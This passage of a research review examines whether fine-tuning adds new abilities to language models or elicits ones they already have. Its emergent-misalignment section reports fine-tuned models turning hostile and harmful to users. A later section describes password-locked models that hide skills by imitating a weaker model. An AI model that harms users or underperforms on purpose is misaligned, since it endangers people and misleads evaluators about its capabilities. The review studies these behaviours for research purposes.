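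In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning taught a model a new way to retrieve facts it had already stored. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on text about 256 invented subjects, each with eight kinds of detail. The model learned the facts from this training, but its accuracy was close to zero on prompts like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where it had to infer from the examples that the next word should be a country.

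They then fine-tuned the model on prompts of this kind for half of the subjects, and it also learned to answer them for the other half. The fine-tuning data contained no facts about those subjects, so the model must have learned them in pretraining. After fine-tuning, its second layer had a distinct pattern for each kind of detail, and replacing one kind's pattern with another's moved the model's answers towards the second kind.

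A simpler, one-layer model shows how this can happen. One attention head finds the subject and rules out details that belong to other subjects. Another identifies which kind of detail is needed to answer the prompt. Under the assumptions of the proof, fine-tuning can leave the stored facts unchanged and change only where the first head attends, while the second learns to infer the kind of detail from the examples.

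This second head also shows how a prediction from the gradients before training can fail. At the first step, the gradient is zero for the weights that determine which words the head attends to. That step changes what the head does with those words, and the gradient becomes non-zero only afterward. The prediction would therefore completely miss the change in which words the head attends to.

The wrapper idea therefore needs qualifying, because although the facts were old, the model couldn't use them in this way before fine-tuning, and no neuron contained a hidden, working ability. The study wasn't designed to teach new facts, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning can't add them. Other experiments have used fine-tuning to teach models invented facts, and *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) found that models learn facts stably but slowly, and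 that doing so takes considerable capacity.

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, provide stronger evidence that fine-tuning reuses old circuits. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt, and then fine-tuned them to refuse one of the two tasks. Models trained equally on both tasks from the start used the same circuit for both, and after fine-tuning they wrongly refused the other task too. Models trained mostly on one task early on used partly separate circuits and made this mistake far less often.

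The researchers copied internal signals between prompts and found that refusal depended on the same components that had performed the original tasks. How far the effects of fine-tuning spread can therefore depend on how pretraining organised the network. The one-step formula predicts this kind of spillover, because tasks that share a circuit also tend to have similar gradients.

### Emergent misalignment

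Narrow training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o for one epoch on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

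Models trained on the same kind of insecure code didn't become misaligned when the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class, so the code alone wasn't the cause. The number of different examples also mattered. For the same number of gradient steps, models trained repeatedly on 500 examples became less misaligned than models trained on 6,000.

Later that year, Soligo and colleagues looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They produced emergent misalignment with only nine rank-1 LoRA adapters, then took the average difference between the model's internal states during misaligned and aligned answers, which gave them a single direction. Removing this direction also greatly reduced misalignment in other models they had trained with larger adapters or on different harmful data. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers without any training.

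The last result means that the later layers of the original model could already turn this direction into harmful answers, so fine-tuning only had to activate it. OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find something similar in GPT-4o. One feature, which was also active on quotations from immoral characters, had a particularly strong effect on misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour.

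The one-step formula suggests why narrow data can have a broad effect. The 6,000 programs differ, so much of what each one teaches is specific to it. But all of them become more likely if the model acts like an assistant that doesn't mind harming users. That common part of the gradient adds up over the training set, as it did with the 24 wordings, and affects answers on every subject. The common shift that makes models temporarily forget old facts is another case of one direction changing many answers.

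### What these methods would miss

Most of these studies start from the original model's parts, so they would easily miss a new one. Chopra's feature dictionary, for example, came from the model before fine-tuning and stayed fixed. Suppose an internal state has three numbers and the dictionary has two features, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If training creates a new feature at (0.3, 0, 0.95), the dictionary shows only a slight activation of the first feature and misses about 90% of the new feature's squared length.

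Real dictionaries are much larger. The largest one Chopra used has 262,144 features for internal states of 1,152 numbers, so it could approximate many new directions by combining old features. A new feature might then appear as an odd mixture of unrelated ones. This could explain why Chopra found many disrupted features with no clear connection to the task, but accidental interference could also explain them.

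Testing the original circuit in a fine-tuned model has a similar weakness. It measures how much the old parts can still do, but anything new appears only as performance the circuit doesn't reproduce, like the 9 or 10 percentage points in Prakash and colleagues' arithmetic models. Their study also mapped only attention heads and left every feed-forward layer active. Training only the attention matrices taught Qwen2.5-1.5B almost no new facts, so a search limited to attention heads would probably miss most of what a model stores when it learns new facts.

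Jain and colleagues recovered an old ability from a fine-tuned network, but this doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also added a new one, because a network can keep one ability and gain another. A small change in the weights doesn't rule it out either. A single fact takes up so few bits that a model can learn many facts while its weights stay almost the same by any overall measure.

A better test would be to train a new feature dictionary on the internal states of both versions of the model and look for features that occur only after fine-tuning. Removing such a feature should destroy the new ability and leave the old ones intact. Adding that feature's direction to the original model would then help show whether the feature itself was new. If the original model immediately gained the ability, its later layers could already use that direction, as in emergent misalignment. If nothing useful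 happened, fine-tuning had probably also changed the parts of the model that use the feature.

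## Judging whether training added an ability or brought one out

A model that already has an ability should need very little information to start using it, while a model that lacks the ability has to learn it from the training data. Measuring how much information the model needs is therefore another way to judge what training added, and it doesn't require finding the parts of the network responsible for the ability.

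### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023 to explain why 1,000 demonstrations were enough to fine-tune LIMA. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They concluded that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

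Nobody could test the main claim of the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis as worded, because the paper that proposed it didn't define knowledge, capabilities or formats. For example, Llama-3-8B kept getting better at school maths up to the largest set of demonstrations. The wording allows a supporter to reply that the model had the ability all along and only became more reliable, and a critic to reply that it learned new maths. An early essay, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, therefore attacked only the more concrete conclusion about small sets of examples.

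The supporting evidence was also hard to compare, because some researchers pointed to the small number of examples, others to the small number of trained weights, and others to prompts that worked without any training.

### Measuring a task by its shortest program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, converted all of this evidence into bits. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ,

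C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with access to θ

The information that the model contains about the task is the length it saves:

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

Suppose we want a program that solves 90% of a set of school maths problems. Without a language model, the program would have to contain everything needed to read a problem, plan the steps and calculate, so it would presumably be very long. With a good model, a few lines of code and a prompt might be enough. The hypothesis is that pretrained models make short programs possible for many useful tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

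Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in three ways:

- **Compressed data.** The program contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them. The model also does the compression, so text that it finds more probable takes fewer bits. The program unpacks one batch, trains on it, and uses the updated model to unpack the next. Later examples therefore take fewer bits if the model is learning.
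- **Adapters.** The program contains trained LoRA matrices, normally at 16 bits per weight. In one variant, training also chooses the ranks and how many bits to use for each weight.
- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt with a few examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and leaves the weights unchanged.

They count the finished program but not the work of finding it. The model's weights and standard Python libraries are free.

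The table shows results for models that had finished only the main stage of pretraining. Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. The translation score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Model | Task | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | School maths | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | School maths | 1.2 million | 78.4% |
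| Olmo3-7B | School maths | 5 million | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | School maths | 50 billion | 58.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 3,992 | 34.4, up from 22.6 |
| Olmo3-7B | Following instructions | 25 million | 68.5% |

The program in the first row takes up 545 bytes, or 4,360 bits. The Python script accounts for at least 2,080 of those bits, which leaves no more than about 2,300 for anything specific to the task. That is far too little to teach a model to read and solve word problems, so Olmo3-32B must already have had most of the ability. Improving its score by another 6 points took about 275 times as many bits, and programs longer than that brought no substantial gain.

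Prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, compressed data among medium ones and adapters among the longest.

### Why long programs prove little

SmolLM3's maths score levelled off only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes). That size probably reflects how the researchers built the program more than how much maths the model lacked. Storing 3 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits, so the program was apparently a complete new set of weights. But the full maths dataset takes only about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that contained the data and repeated the training could in principle produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

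All the measured lengths are upper bounds, because no method can find the shortest program for every task. A short program proves that little information is enough, but a long one may only mean that nobody has found a shorter one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried combining compressed data with a few trained weights, but this didn't produce better programs. They can't tell whether their programs were already close to the shortest possible or the combination was a poor choice.

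They also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo3-7B solved at most 1.1% of the maths problems, whatever the program. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further gain. For following instructions, the program length needed fell from 25 million bits to about 10,000. SmolLM3's best maths score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%.

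Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the shorter programs as a sign that post-training makes what the model learned in pretraining easier to reach. But both models' post-training had included training data for both tasks. SmolLM3's data, for example, contained synthetic questions based on the maths training set. The information in the long programs may therefore have moved into the weights. Programs would become shorter whether post-training taught a new ability or made an old one easier to use, so this result doesn't show which happened. The researchers also ran the comparison on two other tasks to separate out the effect of the training data, but the figures above come from the affected tasks.

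### The critics and the replies

Raghavendra and colleagues, and Lambert in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), take the hypothesis to imply that performance should level off after a few examples, and object that it usually keeps improving. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information a model needs depends on the target score, which is why they included the score in their definition. A model may need very little information to reach 72% and vastly more to reach 95%.

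This reply makes the hypothesis measurable, but no result can contradict it until someone sets how short a program must be, and how high a score it must reach, to count as evidence for it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately leave both thresholds open.

Lambert objects mainly to the word "superficial". In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, he argues that small sets of demonstrations can improve ratings of a chatbot's answers without improving harder abilities. Reinforcement learning on maths problems, by contrast, can lead a base model to write out long reasoning and score higher on many other tests. He also cites OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 through better post-training, with almost no change to its pretraining. His later lecture slides describe the hypothesis as the strong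 version of the view that post-training only changes style.

Yet the same essay defends the idea that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour the base model already has. Lambert's main evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand maths problems can beat supervised fine-tuning on millions of examples. He accepts that fine-tuning can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. His position is closer to that of Vergara-Browne and colleagues than it first appears, because a large improvement can require little information, as when Olmo3-32B gained at least 42 percentage points from 545 bytes.

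Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define superficial knowledge more narrowly, as knowledge a model can gain by retraining only its output layer. They train this layer to match the answers of a fully aligned model. The words this changes are mostly stylistic, and retraining the layer isn't enough for maths, so they conclude that training on reasoning isn't superficial.

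Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the method on Olmo3-7B and found that it produced long programs and low scores. The programs are long because the output layer is large. In a model with internal states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that layer has 410 million weights and takes 6.6 billion bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can read. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but Chen and colleagues' result still shows that fine-tuning for maths changes more than the choice of words.

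### Testing the measure on arbitrary facts

School maths is a favourable case for the hypothesis, because pretraining text contains so much of it. Arbitrary facts are a harder test. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the codes of 800 medical terms from a list of 18,961. If any code on the list could belong to any term, picking the right one takes

log₂ 18,961 ≈ 14.2 bits

Specifying the 800 codes takes about 11,400 bits. A model can't work the codes out through general ability, since nothing about the word "ataxia" implies the code HP:0001251. It must either have stored them in pretraining or learn them from the fine-tuning data. The estimate is rough, because related terms may have neighbouring codes, which would lower it, and a model that doesn't know which codes exist needs more bits.

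Before fine-tuning, the model gave 22 of the codes correctly, and by the end it had learned roughly 575. The 553 added codes represent about 7,900 bits, or slightly less because the model already had partial information about a few of them. Fine-tuning therefore added information that the model didn't have, though it probably didn't change the model's general abilities.

A short program shows that an ability was already in the model only if the task would need a much longer program without the model. Storing all 800 codes takes 11,400 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes. That is about 2.6 times the length of the whole program that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on maths, but it is still short by the standards of these experiments. A program for the codes would be nearly the same length without the model, so the model contributes almost nothing. For maths, the program without the model would presumably be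 enormous, but nobody has a good way to estimate its length.

### Counting only what carries over to new examples

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much of the information in the training data helps a model predict new examples. For n training examples,

excess description length = sum of the losses just before training on each example − n × final loss on new examples

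For example, a model's losses on four successive examples might be 6, 3, 2 and 1 bits. If its final loss on new examples is 1 bit per example, the excess is 12 − 4 = 8 bits.

If the labels are random, the excess is about zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples. It would also be about zero for the medical codes if the new examples were terms the model hadn't been trained on, even though the model had stored thousands of bits. This measure therefore suits skills, but for facts the new examples should be different questions about the same facts.

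Bringing out an ability and teaching one should produce different patterns as the training set grows. When the model already has the ability, the excess per example falls from the beginning, because one example can be enough to settle which of several known rules applies. When the model lacks the ability, the excess per example may rise at first, because the model needs several pieces before it can use any of them. Learning the answer format can obscure the pattern, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

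Their companion experiments used Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a TinyStories model, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, they taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, before the task they wanted to measure. The pattern for that task then changed from that of teaching an ability to that of bringing one out, and the information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different tasks, because the researchers knew they had added the missing skill. *Bits That Count* likewise reports that bringing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level.

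Results are similar for the number of weights trained. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

### Which answers the model could already reach

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (May 2026), Li and Liu propose judging training by what a model can produce in practice. Every answer has some probability above zero, so they ask whether the model can reach it with a realistic amount of sampling and search. Training elicits an ability when it makes answers the model could already reach more likely, and creates one when it brings new answers within reach. The table lists their four cases and a test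 for each.

| Before training, the right answer is | Test on the original model | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Common | It appears in ordinary samples | Make it more consistent |
| Rare | It appears among many samples | Select it and make it common |
| Behind a series of unlikely steps | It appears only with search, tools or feedback on the steps | Help the model get through the intermediate steps |
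| Out of reach | It doesn't appear even with these aids | Supply new information or a different way of learning |

The first two cases are elicitation. Elicitation is easy to mistake for adding an ability because a rare answer can suddenly become common. Suppose a wrong answer starts out 1,000 times as likely as the right one, and the model is trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. If the right answer earns 6β more reward than the wrong one, the ideal solution makes it 0.4 times as likely as the wrong one. If it earns 8β more, it becomes three times as likely. The test score may therefore jump even though the model could produce both answers from the start.

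Li and Liu argue that the name of the training method doesn't tell us whether training added an ability or brought one out. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model answers it could never have found itself, if a stronger model or a search program wrote the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning can simply make existing answers more common. A fair comparison would therefore compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on solutions approved by the same checker. They agree that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but only when search, tools or new information change which answers the model can find.

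Their framework is a proposal without experiments, and its result depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose that before training, a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A test with 256 attempts would find a solution only 2.5% of the time, so it would usually suggest that training added the ability. A test with 30,000 attempts would find one 95% of the time and suggest that training brought out an ability the model already had. Anyone who claims that training added an ability therefore has to report the number of attempts.

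Lucky guesses are another problem, because random guessing would produce the right code for any of the medical terms given enough attempts. Whoever picked out that code would be supplying the missing 14.2 bits of information, so the results need to be compared with chance.

### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

In most experiments, nobody knows whether the original model already had the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by hiding skills themselves. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance.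 Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models recovered only part of their skill, however many demonstrations were used.

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid skills in a different way in *The Elicitation Game*. Fine-tuning was again effective at bringing them out, more so than putting examples in the prompt or adjusting the model's internal states. So if a few good examples produce most of a gain, the model probably had the skill already. A slow gain is weaker evidence that the model lacked the skill, because poor demonstrations can also slow learning. Skills that a model has never used reliably may also be harder to bring out than skills that researchers have just hidden.

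### A procedure for one training run

These methods fail in different ways, so combining them makes sense. In these steps, "the original model" means the model just before the fine-tuning run.

1. **Divide the claim into parts.** Score the format, the facts and the skill separately, on questions that appear in neither the training data nor the model's earlier data. A gain in format alone says nothing about the other two.
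2. **Give the original model a good prompt.** Include clear instructions, a few worked examples and, in a separate test, the facts from the training data. Any gain from instructions and examples alone points to an ability that the model already had. A further gain from the facts points to missing information.
3. **Sample the original model many times.** Fix the number of attempts in advance, compare the results with random guessing, and check the working as well as the answers. If valid solutions appear, training has probably made them more common.
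4. **Train fresh copies on smaller sets.** Sets of 1, 8, 64 and 512 good demonstrations are a reasonable start, with enough epochs for each. If most of the gain comes from the smallest sets, the skill was probably there already. If accuracy keeps rising after the format is right, teaching becomes more likely.
5. **Count the arbitrary information.** Multiply the number of facts that the model newly recalls by log₂ of the number of plausible answers to each. Those bits had to come from the training data.
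6. **Run a control.** Repeat the training with shuffled answers or random rewards. Whatever gain remains can't come from the content of the correct answers.

In an invented example, a shipping company fine-tunes a model on 2,000 worked price quotes that use 300 four-digit depot codes. The share of correct quotes rises from 20% to 80%. The original model gets 35% right with five worked examples in its prompt, and 72% when the depot codes are added. When the company samples the original model 200 times with this longer prompt on each problem it still gets wrong, it finds a valid solution to nearly all of them.

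The worked examples account for about 15 points of the gain and the codes for another 37. The last 8 points probably come from making correct calculations more consistent. The codes contain up to 300 × log₂ 10,000, or about 4,000, bits of information that the model lacked. The company can say that training added the depot codes and made the model better at using arithmetic it already had. To claim that training created a new skill, it would need problems that the original model couldn't solve even when given the codes, good examples and many more attempts.
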